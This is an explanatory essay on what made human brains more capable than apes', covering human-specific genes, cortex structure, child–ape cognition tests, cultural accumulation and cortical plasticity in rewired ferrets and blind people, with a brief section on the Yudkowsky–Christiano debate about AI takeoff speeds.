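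- In fetuses of the marmoset, a small monkey, the gene enlarged the cortex and added a fold. Lancaster calls the increase in size "subtle but significant".

Fischer and colleagues also cite a study in which adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex and did better on cognitive tests. This is the most direct evidence that such a gene can improve cognitive ability as well as enlarge the cortex, though the improvement was slight and left the mice far from human intelligence.

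*ARHGAP11B* may well have helped to enlarge the human brain, but people can evidently grow up healthy without it. Lancaster reports that a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy people includes several with no working copy. She does not think this rules out an important role, since similar genes may cover for a missing one. But her examples of gene families with such backup are *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2*, and *ARHGAP11B* belongs to neither. Its effect on upper layers also fits poorly with human anatomy, because those layers are no thicker in people than in other apes.

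The case for *NOTCH2NL* is stronger in some ways. These genes are partial copies of *NOTCH2*, which helps cells signal to one another, and they keep radial glia dividing for longer before they produce neurons. Other apes have similar copies but don't seem to make a stable protein from them, probably because their copies lack a deletion of four DNA letters. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) dates the working human versions to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, near the start of the main growth in brain size. One version, *NOTCH2NLA*, was present in every human genome examined in that study, and nobody in Lancaster's database lacks it entirely.

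But more radial glia may not be enough. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues, 2025) tested another version, *NOTCH2NLB*, and a neighbouring human gene, *NBPF14*, in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids. *NOTCH2NLB* alone enlarged the pool of radial glia without producing more basal progenitors. *NBPF14* caused more daughter cells to leave the inner surface of the developing cortex. In mice, the share still attached to that surface after a day fell from 66% to 43%. Together, the two genes increased the number of basal progenitors without using up the stem cells that make them.

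Eşiyok and colleagues think this pairing was essential to the growth of the human cortex. But Real and colleagues found that *NOTCH2NLB* was missing from 23 of 69 sets of human chromosomes, because a copy of *NOTCH2NLA* had overwritten it. The proteins these two genes encode differ very little, so one may be able to substitute for the other. If so, the exact pairing matters less than Eşiyok and colleagues suggest.

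### What stayed the same and what changed

The experiments mostly concern the number of cells. Lancaster's review also covers what kinds of cells they are and how they connect.

| Feature | Humans compared with other great apes |
|---|---|
| Layers of the cortex | Same six layers, similar thickness |
| Types of neuron | None yet shown to be unique to humans |
| Proportions of cell types in each layer | No difference found |
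| Brain volume | About 3.3 times the chimpanzee average |
| Cortical neurons | About twice as many |
| Dendritic spines per neuron | About four times as many as in chimpanzees |

Researchers have suggested that several types of neuron are unique to humans. The best known are von Economo neurons, but researchers later found them in other mammals. The rosehip neuron is still a candidate, but only because researchers have compared humans with mice and not yet with apes. A comparison of the prefrontal cortex in humans and other species found only one cell type unique to humans, a kind of microglia, which are the brain's immune cells. This is good evidence that human intelligence did not require new types of neuron.

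The number of connections in the cortex grew more than the number of neurons. If people have twice as many neurons as chimpanzees and four times as many spines on each, they have about eight times as many spines in the cortex, and most spines hold a synapse. The fourfold figure is less certain than the neuron counts because it depends on samples from a few cortical areas. The eightfold increase is probably more relevant than the doubling of neurons for comparisons with the parameters of an artificial network.

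Human neurons also mature slowly. When researchers transplanted human and chimpanzee neurons into rodents, the human ones grew their branches more slowly at first but ended up with a more complex shape. The pace therefore seems to be set inside the cells. Human-specific copies of the gene *SRGAP2* may contribute, since one of them makes mouse neurons mature more slowly and grow more spines. Slow development keeps the brain adjustable for longer, which could help children learn, though children who are helpless for years need a lot of care.

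Gene activity differs too. When researchers compared single cells from people, chimpanzees, bonobos and macaques, the largest changes specific to humans were in astrocytes and the precursors of oligodendrocytes, which are supporting cells rather than neurons. Astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and oligodendrocytes insulate the fibres that carry signals between neurons.

Some electrical properties of human neurons look unusual, but nobody knows whether they arose after the split. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2021), in *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*, recorded from one class of neuron in ten mammals. In nine species, cell size and the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane followed a common rule. Human cells allowed much less flow than the rule predicted, which might save energy. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials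 and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found that some branches of human neurons respond strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one. In a model, this allowed a single branch to detect when exactly one of two inputs was active, a task that modellers had thought needed several neurons. Neither study included other apes, so chimpanzee neurons may have the same properties.

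The enlargement was also uneven. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that the association areas, which combine information from several senses, are larger in people than the trend among other primates predicts. This counts against the idea that the human brain is a uniformly enlarged ape brain, but it is compatible with the scalable cortex hypothesis, which allows for uneven growth.

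### Few genes or many changes?

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in too many places for us to conclude from *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* that a handful of mutations turned an ape's brain into a human one. More than 35 million single letters of DNA differ, and insertions, deletions and other rearrangements affect over 90 million more. Roughly half of these changes happened on our side of the split. Most probably do nothing, but if even one in a thousand of the single-letter changes on our side mattered, that would be about 17,000 changes.

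Many of the most likely candidates are in human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same through most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in our lineage. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) reports about 3,000 known regions, with an average length of 260 letters, and links one of them to flexible thinking. Nearly all of them lie outside genes, and many act as switches that control when and where a gene is active. In cell tests, the human and chimpanzee versions behaved differently for 30 to 60% of the regions tested. Lancaster still expects only a very small percentage to matter much for the brain.

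One much-discussed region, HARE5, controls a gene that affects how progenitors divide. Mouse embryos with the human version grew a larger cortex than those with the chimpanzee version. Franchini and Pollard (2015), in *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, point out several weaknesses in the experiment. For instance, the mice may have carried different numbers of copies of the region. The region also has six changes on the chimpanzee lineage and ten on the human lineage, so the human changes may not be responsible for the larger cortex.

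More recent work suggests that many of these changes have small effects. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (2026) tested two switches that are active in human radial glia. Both worked in human organoids, but the chimpanzee versions were only slightly weaker, and the difference was not statistically significant. Silencing one of the two switches in human organoids had little effect on the gene it was supposed to control.

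The short list of well-understood genes partly reflects what is easy to find. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* (Florio, Heide and colleagues, 2018) identified 15 human-specific genes that are especially active in the progenitors of the fetal cortex, and researchers have tested only a few in detail. A gene that doubles the number of progenitors produces an obvious result within days, but no organoid experiment would reveal a slight change in the wiring between two regions, which might affect thought just as much.

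Correlations don't help much to narrow the list. Keeney, Dumas and Sikela (2014), in *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor*, studied a short protein sequence that occurs about 272 times in the human genome, 125 times in the chimpanzee's and 35 times in the macaque's. Across primates, the number of copies correlates almost perfectly with the number of cortical neurons. But so would any feature that increases steadily from monkeys to apes to people, and Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of a causal link.

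A few changes probably account for much of the brain's extra size, but nobody knows how many more it took to make that size useful. The number of additional changes matters more for estimating how much design information was needed.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the gap

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that natural selection took only a few million years to get from something like an ape to us, even though it was still a blind process and the selection pressure stayed roughly the same. If each gain in intelligence had needed far more search or far more brain than the one before, progress should have slowed drastically. Larger brains also use more energy, so each enlargement must have brought enough benefit to make up for it. Yudkowsky infers that small improvements in a mind can have large benefits, and that an AI able to improve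 its own design might advance very quickly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the ancestors of chimpanzees gained little from being good at technology or at building up culture, so selection may have left simple ways of improving those abilities unused. Once those abilities became useful, evolution could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, aim for useful abilities all along, so Christiano expects them to pick up easy gains as they go, without a sudden jump like the one between apes and people.

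The two agree that fairly simple changes to an ape could produce much greater technological ability. They disagree about why evolution had not already made those changes, and so about whether to expect something similar in AI.

The fossils give Yudkowsky some support. Brain growth did not slow as brains got larger, and Püschel and colleagues' analysis found that it sped up. But growth shows only that larger brains helped their owners survive and reproduce. If people were mainly competing with one another, each generation might have needed a bigger brain just to keep up with its rivals, even if the extra tissue added little to its ability to solve other problems. The "small changes" are also larger than they look, given the possible eightfold increase in spines and the unknown number of useful mutations.

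Christiano's explanation fits the timing better. Stone tools came before the main growth in brain size, as we would expect if a new way of life made intelligence more valuable. The first form of *ARHGAP11B* also appeared some two million years before brains began to grow much, but this is weaker evidence because the later mutation that made it effective could have come at any point in between. The ordinary pace of change also suggests that brains had stayed small because selection did not favor larger ones. But chimpanzees use tools and pass the skill on to their young, so selection had favored such abilities to some extent.

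It is less clear that AI developers are in a different position from evolution. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and it could in principle gain an ability nobody aimed for. But developers test for useful skills and change the training to improve them, which evolution could not do. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how well those tests detect new abilities while they are still weak.

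His claim about apes is easier to check. If human brains gained most in areas that selection had previously done little to improve, people should far outperform chimpanzees at technology but have a much smaller lead on problems that both species' ancestors faced, such as finding food and keeping track of rivals.

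## Children and apes compared: general capacity, social learning and culture

Researchers have three main explanations of what people gained from a larger brain. The first is that it improved all our mental abilities, including memory, speed of learning and reasoning. The second is that evolution added a few special abilities, such as language or a talent for reading other people's intentions. The third is that people became good enough at learning from one another for knowledge to build up over generations. On this view, much of what looks like intelligence is knowledge passed down from other people.

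Comparing young children with apes can help tell these two explanations apart, because young children have human brains but have not yet absorbed much culture. If people simply have more general capacity, toddlers should beat apes at tasks of every kind. If the main difference is in learning from others, toddlers should be ahead mostly on social tasks.

### One set of tests for three species

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year. The apes lived in sanctuaries, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on 16 tasks. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as its hiding place moved or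 choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

| Tasks | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
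| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (what others see and intend) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that people have evolved specialised social skills, which children use to acquire everything else. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that a later analysis of the scores found no general factor of intelligence, and they reject the idea that people just have more "cerebral horsepower". The results also fit part of Christiano's argument about apes, because toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on the kind of problem involved in foraging, which the ancestors of both species had faced for millions of years.

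The tie on causality, however, depends on a single trial in which participants could rake in a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Children did better on the other three causality tasks, and excluding the stick trial, they lead by 80% to 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

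The children's lead on social tasks depends heavily on the social learning score, which came from only three trials. Leaving it out cuts their lead over chimpanzees from 38 percentage points to 20. In one trial, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers copied the method, while the apes tried to bite the tube open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. A low score on these trials may partly reflect a preference for one's own method.

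In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), the primatologists de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten objected to the test conditions. The children sat with a parent, received spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, received no instructions and faced a human. Herrmann's team replied that most of these handicaps would have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too. They argued that only the experimenter's species could affect the social tasks in particular, and the one study they knew of that directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. The children were also shyer than the apes.

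That reply answers the objection about simple discomfort, but familiarity with people could still matter. Herrmann and her colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. A golden retriever has about a tenth as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so this kind of social skill evidently does not need a large cortex. It may need a history of living with people, either over the history of a species, as with dogs, or over an individual's life, as with toddlers.

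The tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence against a difference in general capacity than it looks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. If the tests can barely separate a macaque from a chimpanzee, which has roughly four times as many cortical neurons, they could also miss a real difference between a chimpanzee and a child. The toddlers also had years of brain development ahead of them, while most of the chimpanzees were much older.

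### Memory and the ABAB problem

The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi think that nearly all such comparisons are confounded. Any test of language, tool use or social understanding also requires the participant to remember, attend and learn. If people are better at these, they will do better on every test, and a researcher who studies only one ability will mistake a general advantage for a special one. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that the main genetic change increased how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time.

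They list some large differences between people and other primates on tasks that have little to do with social life or language. In one task, the subject must pick the odd one out of three objects to find food. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees took 2,208, and children aged three to five took 203. Macaques needed 400 trials to tell sequences apart as well as people did after 30. Baboons can reliably repeat a sequence of three or four locations on a screen, and people can repeat six.

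Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the seemingly small difference between holding four items in mind and holding six can determine whether an animal finds any rules at all. In the sequence ABAB, for example, the repetition appears only with the fourth item. A learner who can hold only two or three items cannot see that a pair is repeating, and can only memorise fragments.

They generalised the point with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a given sequence. In simplified form, memorising n items takes n units of memory, while a rule such as "repeat AB" takes a fixed amount, c, however long the sequence is. The rule saves memory only when n is greater than c, so a learner whose memory holds fewer than c items can never hold a sequence long enough for the rule to help. In the model, patterns began to emerge once memory exceeded four or five items. A small increase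 in memory across that threshold turns a learner that memorises into one that generalises, and the rules it finds apply to sequences of any length.

This shows how a difference of degree could become a difference of kind. It is less clear that apes fall below the threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves describe chimpanzees that learned to touch briefly flashed numerals in order. With five numerals, their accuracy was generally within the human range, though they had practised for a year. Seven-month-old babies also complicate the threshold explanation. According to *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026), they can pick up a pattern such as XYX from spoken syllables and recognise it in new ones. That pattern has only three items, so capacity may not be the only difference, and people may also be unusually inclined to look for patterns.

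Cantlon and Piantadosi support the argument with a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. But any brain of fixed size, including ours, falls below that limit when inputs are long enough, so the theorem is only an analogy. Cantlon and Piantadosi also attribute greater capacity to more densely packed neurons, but squirrel monkeys' neurons are more densely packed than ours. The total number of neurons, perhaps along with the number of synapses, is a better candidate explanation.

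Trial counts may also measure something besides capacity. The published debate about this has mostly concerned a narrower hypothesis, that people have a special memory for sequences. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, had an experimenter drop two things into an opaque tube, one after the other. A reward stayed within reach only if a ball of paper went in first to block its fall. In one version, the experimenter then tipped the reward out of the tube. In the other, the same order earned the same reward from a separate box, so the order seemed arbitrary. Children chose correctly 78% of the time in the first version and 52% in the second, and did not do equally well on both until they were 11.

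One chimpanzee mastered the first version after 324 trials, whereas bonobos had failed to learn an earlier, arbitrary task within 2,400. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that no chimpanzee had succeeded within the planned 300 trials and no monkey had reached the test. They are right that the apes did badly, and one chimpanzee is too few to show that the framing helped. The children's results are more informative, because their scores differed by 26 points between two tasks with the same sequences. Some of the gap between species on arbitrary tasks may therefore come from people guessing sooner what the experimenter wants. These results are still consistent with humans having greater general capacity, but the ratios of trial counts probably exaggerate the difference.

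### Is language a special adaptation?

Language is the most obvious candidate for a special ability. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reviews decades of attempts to teach it to animals. The chimpanzee Washoe learned over 300 signs. The longest recorded utterance by another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was a repetitive request for an orange that contained 16 signs, only five of them different. Two-year-old children already produce varied, grammatical sentences. Laland and Seed infer that language depends on distinctively human evolved cognition as well as a distinctive upbringing.

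Cantlon and Piantadosi favor memory as the explanation for the same gap. They describe a study in which a child and a bonobo received similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo could use word order to tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. It had particular trouble with longer requests, such as one to hand over both peas and sweet potatoes. This looks more like limited memory than a lack of grammar, though a study of one bonobo can't settle the question.

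The evidence from brain anatomy is mixed. Lancaster notes that other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions. But *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (2025) points out that the bundle of fibres directly connecting the frontal and temporal language areas is reduced in other primates, including chimpanzees, and does not reach as far. The stronger connection in people could be an adaptation for language or a by-product of the enlargement of the areas it connects.

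Learning a language also seems to change how people think. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) studied deaf and hard-of-hearing children, some of whom got access to a language late. Those who got it late had trouble keeping track of small quantities, which even babies can normally do. The paper suggests that missing out on language may alter abilities that are present from very early in life. So a difference between an adult human and an ape can reflect what the human has learned, even on a task that involves no words.

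Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait unique to humans explains our abilities. They describe people as all-rounders whose skills reinforce one another. For example, language makes teaching easier, and teaching spreads better tools. People may still have special adaptations, but this view makes it unlikely that engineers have to discover one missing component.

### How culture accumulates

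The cultural account starts from the fact that people know far more than any of them could work out alone. Its supporters disagree about how much is inborn. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the 2007 study, emphasises an evolved ability to share goals and attention. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on accumulated knowledge, and argues that large, well-connected groups produce better technology than small ones. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes the least to genes. She argues that children learn from the people around them even how to imitate and how to infer what others think, and that genes mainly supply better general learning and a more sociable temperament.

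Kliesch's hypothesis, as Moore (2025) explains it in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, is that much of our social attention comes from a helpless first year. Human babies are mentally alert long before they can move around. A young chimpanzee can go and explore, but a baby has to learn by watching its caregivers, and on this view the habit lasts. If Kliesch is right, genes might not have to supply dedicated machinery for social thought to produce the children's lead in the 2007 tests.

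Children are much better at copying than at inventing. Laland and Seed report that until they are eight or nine, children do not outperform other flexible tool users at making a tool on their own, such as a hook bent from wire. A crow has also solved that task. But children copy so faithfully that they reproduce pointless steps that chimpanzees leave out, such as tapping a box before reaching into it. This habit is useful for learning a technique when nobody in the group understands how it works.

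The most direct experimental evidence comes from a 2012 study in which Lewis Dean, Laland and others gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box whose later stages built on earlier ones. Only the children showed cumulative learning, and the individuals who did best received the most teaching and spoken instruction and copied the most. This correlation does not show that teaching and copying caused the success. Cantlon and Piantadosi would add that a three-stage solution is also harder to remember than a one-stage solution.

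Copying also has a threshold, because a technique lasts only if each expert leaves at least one successor on average. A small improvement in learning could therefore sustain a culture that would otherwise die out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a technique has ten steps and each expert teaches two learners. If a learner gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance of acquiring the whole technique is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Each expert then leaves 0.7 successors on average, and the technique dies out. If accuracy rises to 99%, the chance is about 90%, each expert leaves 1.8 successors, and the technique spreads.

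### Signs from 40,000 years ago

Archaeology can show what people with brains like ours did before they had much accumulated knowledge. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) analysed about 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany that people occupied between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. The objects, many carved from mammoth ivory, carry more than 3,000 deliberate marks, including notches, crosses and dots.

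The researchers compared the sequences with protocuneiform, the marks on Mesopotamian clay tablets that preceded writing. One of their measures was entropy, the average information per sign in bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each type of sign. A row of identical notches has an entropy of zero. One ivory-age sequence, with two crosses, twelve notches and two gaps, has 1.06 bits per sign. On this and three related measures, the cave sequences closely resembled the earliest protocuneiform, from about 3500 to 3350 BC. Computer classifiers did no better at telling the cave sequences from protocuneiform than if they had always guessed the more common label, but they separated the cave signs from modern writing almost perfectly.

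The makers chose marks to suit the object. Crosses appear on horses, mammoths and tools but never on human figures, and dots appear on human figures but never on tools. Bentz and Dutkiewicz say that the signs were not writing, since they repeat far too much to represent speech. They connect their result to Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory and suggest that these hunter-gatherers already had the information capacity to create something like protocuneiform. That is reasonable as a minimum estimate, but the entropy of the marks doesn't measure the full capacity of the people who made them, because a mathematician keeping a tally also produces a very repetitive sequence.

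The later history of these signs is better evidence for the importance of culture, because two groups of people with similar brains started from statistically similar signs and only one developed writing. In Mesopotamia, the number of signs grew from 47 to 838 within a few centuries, and within about a thousand years scribes were writing Sumerian. Bentz and Dutkiewicz attribute this to a growing economy that needed more elaborate records. The information density of the German signs did not change noticeably in 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, and then the signs disappeared.

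### What each explanation implies for the four costs

| If the main change was in | Design information | Search | Computation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Little beyond an ape's brain | Short, starting from an ape | High, since capacity does the work | About one lifetime |
| Special adaptations | More for each adaptation | Longer, since evolution had to find each one | Possibly lower | Less, because of better priors |
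| Culture | Little beyond a good learner | Long, but mostly done by people | Moderate for each brain | One lifetime, plus what earlier generations learned |

The evidence best supports a mixture of general capacity and culture. Apes that people raise and train from infancy do not acquire human abilities, so culture can't be the whole explanation. Nor can capacity, since people had brains as large as ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote or farmed. The case for special adaptations is weaker, though the difference in language wiring and babies' sensitivity to patterns are reasons not to dismiss it. Either way, evolution may have had to add fairly little design information to an ape.

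Accumulating this knowledge took a very large number of people, most of whom added nothing lasting, and whole traditions vanished. But passing it on takes much less effort than discovering it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimates that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, and Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that knowing a language takes about 12.5 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. A machine that learns from human writing, as language models do, can start from this knowledge without repeating the search that produced it. A machine with an equally good learning system but no access to human culture might do no better than a child growing up outside any society. Herrmann and her colleagues expect that such a child would develop few distinctively human skills.

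## Rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of blind people

If general capacity explains much of human intelligence, it would help to know whether the cortex is a general learner, so that a larger one has more of the same ability. In 1978, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that one procedure runs throughout the cortex. He based this on decades of recording from the brains of cats and monkeys, and on the similar layers and narrow columns of cells in different regions. On this view, what a region does depends on its connections rather than on anything special about its tissue. The visual cortex would handle sight because it receives signals from the eyes, and the motor cortex would control movement because of where its output goes.

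This would greatly reduce the design information a brain needs. A genome could describe one procedure and a plan for connecting the regions, with no separate design for each ability. The idea also predicts that a region given a different input should learn to do a different job, which researchers can test.

### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain with a separate station for each sense. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, Schneider discovered in newborn hamsters that destroying one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye makes the surviving fibres grow into places that normally receive little or no visual input. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues adapted the method to ferrets and published their first results in 1988.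 The procedure has three stages:

1. Soon after birth, the researchers damage a part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus.
2. Fibres from the eye grow into the auditory thalamus, which has lost its own input.
3. The auditory thalamus keeps its normal connections to the auditory cortex, and now sends it signals from the eye.

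The surgery does not touch the cortex, so any visual organisation that appears there must depend on the new signals. The auditory cortex normally maps pitch along one dimension, from low to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of the visual field.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for a more specific feature of vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle are grouped in patches, and patches for all the angles meet at points called pinwheels, like the spokes of a wheel. The rewired auditory cortex of four ferrets had both the patches and the pinwheels, and its individual cells were as sharply tuned as cells in V1. The auditory cortex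 of two normal ferrets showed no visual activity.

But the map was much less orderly than a normal one. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1, and its patches were larger. The sideways connections within the rewired cortex had also only partly come to resemble those in V1. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one point, it marked about 12 clusters of connected cells in both the rewired cortex and V1, but only four in the normal auditory cortex. The clusters in the rewired cortex were smaller than those in the normal auditory cortex but larger than those in V1.

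In a companion study, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use this activity to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that they rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, whereas they would have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound.

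The researchers then damaged parts of the ferrets' brains, as Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the ferrets able to respond to sounds but almost unable to respond to the light, so they had been using the auditory cortex to see it.

The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrower ones through the rewired pathway, though they could not see stripes as fine as a normal ferret can. Sur took the shortfall as a sign of genetic limits, and said in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that the environment does not write on a blank slate. But *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (1992) notes that only one population of retinal cells grows into the auditory thalamus,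 so poorer signals to the rewired cortex may explain part of the shortfall.

Incoming signals also shape the cortex in normal development. Around birth, the circuits for touch and vision in a mouse's brain are not yet separate. They separate only when waves of spontaneous activity arrive from the retina, according to a study reported by Medical Xpress (2022). When researchers blocked the waves with a drug, the circuits stayed mixed.

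### Braille, grammar and arithmetic

People born blind provide a natural version of the experiment. Their visual cortex, in the occipital lobe at the back of the head, never receives signals from the eyes. But in 1996 Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from an early age and found that their visual cortex became active when they read Braille. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites this result to support the view that the neocortex is "essentially a blank slate at birth".

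A scan can't show whether the activity does anything useful, so researchers test this with transcranial magnetic stimulation. A coil held against the head sends brief magnetic pulses that disturb the tissue beneath it. In one study that Makin and Krakauer discuss, pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made in reading Braille, compared with pulses fired into the air. In another, pulses over V1 interfered with a task about the meanings of words.

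Language is a more surprising use of the visual cortex than touch. Braille reading and vision both involve recognising shapes, but understanding a spoken sentence has little in common with seeing. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and more strongly still to sentences with complicated grammar. In one study, people with more of this activity also did better on a grammar test. Similar language tasks do not engage the visual cortex of sighted people. In blind people, other parts of the visual cortex become more active as arithmetic gets harder.

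Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) conclude in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* that young cortex can take on a very wide range of jobs. If so, the effects should be strongest in people who have never seen. *Neuroplasticity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says that large-scale changes occur only when a sense is missing from birth. The evidence in Xiao and colleagues is less clear-cut. The visual cortex's responses to speech and arithmetic are stronger or more differentiated in people born blind, but people who lose their sight later can also come to use part of it to recognise voices.

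### Makin and Krakauer's case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer think researchers have misread nearly all of these findings. They count a region as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby changes what the animal or person can do. They argue that none of the classic cases meets all three conditions, and that injury or deprivation strengthens connections and abilities that were already present.

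Their explanation fits several textbook examples well. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for some months, after which nearly all the cells they recorded in V1 responded only to the open eye. Most of those cells receive signals from both eyes in a normal cat, so the change needed only a shift in the strength of existing connections, though textbooks describe it as the open eye taking over the other's territory.

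A similar takeover appears in the brain's map of the hand. When a monkey loses a finger, the areas for the neighbouring fingers seem to expand into the vacant space. One human study reproduced this by numbing the index finger with an injection, but found the same expansion in scans taken before the injection when it left the index finger out of the analysis. Such maps label each point with the finger that activates it most, so they don't show the weaker responses to other fingers that were already there.

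Children who suffer a stroke around birth are a harder case. Some of those with damage to the left side of the brain, which usually dominates in language, go on to speak normally using the right side. Makin and Krakauer reply that the right side takes part in language in healthy people too. They describe someone born without a left temporal lobe whose language areas were in the corresponding places on the right. They add that most children recover poorly from such strokes and have lifelong disabilities, which would be odd if any healthy cortex could take over from any other.

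*Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* describes two proposed routes by which touch and sound could reach the visual cortex of blind people. The first may exist in everyone, carrying signals too weak to notice in people who can see. The second runs through the thalamus, along extra connections that form early in life and would normally disappear in competition with signals from the eyes.

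The magnetic stimulation results are also weaker than they look. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the area that receives touch from the reading hand. If the visual cortex were only helping to process touch, disrupting it should not impair reading more than disrupting the touch area does. The effects of repeated pulses spread to other regions, so it is hard to tell which region's disruption impaired reading.

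The visual cortex evidently doesn't lose its capacity for sight either. Children born with dense cataracts, some as old as 12, could make out some things immediately after surgeons removed the cataracts. They also experienced an illusion in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another. This is good evidence that years of other activity had not erased the cortex's visual organisation, though some of the children may have seen a little light through the cataracts.

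### Deaf cats and rewired ferrets

Deaf cats provide the clearest support for a middle position. In a study of three cats deafened soon after birth, researchers temporarily switched off small patches of cortex by cooling them. One patch lies in a higher auditory area that normally helps cats locate sounds. Cooling it on one side left the deaf cats almost unable to locate lights on the opposite side, while hearing cats lost only their ability to locate sounds there. In the deaf cats, the area was still used to locate things, but now by sight.

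Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision. Makin and Krakauer infer that primary areas cannot switch between senses, even after a lifetime without input. The ferrets suggest a different interpretation, because their primary auditory cortex came to process visual input once fibres from the eye could reach it. In a deaf cat, visual signals may have no good route to that area. If so, the limit comes from the wiring and is weak evidence about what the tissue could learn.

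Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and that the animals needed this cortex to see the light. They object that detecting a light is a generic task and did not require the newly formed map of angles. They quote the 1988 paper's suggestion that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on their input whichever sense it comes from.

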